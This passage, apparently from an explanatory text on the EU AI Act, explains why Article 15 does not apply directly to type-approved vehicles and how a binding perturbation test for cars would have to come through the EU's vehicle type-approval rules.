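Article 15 also does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws separately and exempts AI systems under those laws from most of its provisions. Instead, it amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. A binding perturbation test for cars in the EU would therefore have to come through the type-approval rules, and those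 who write it would have to choose the observer, the range of changes and the permitted error themselves.
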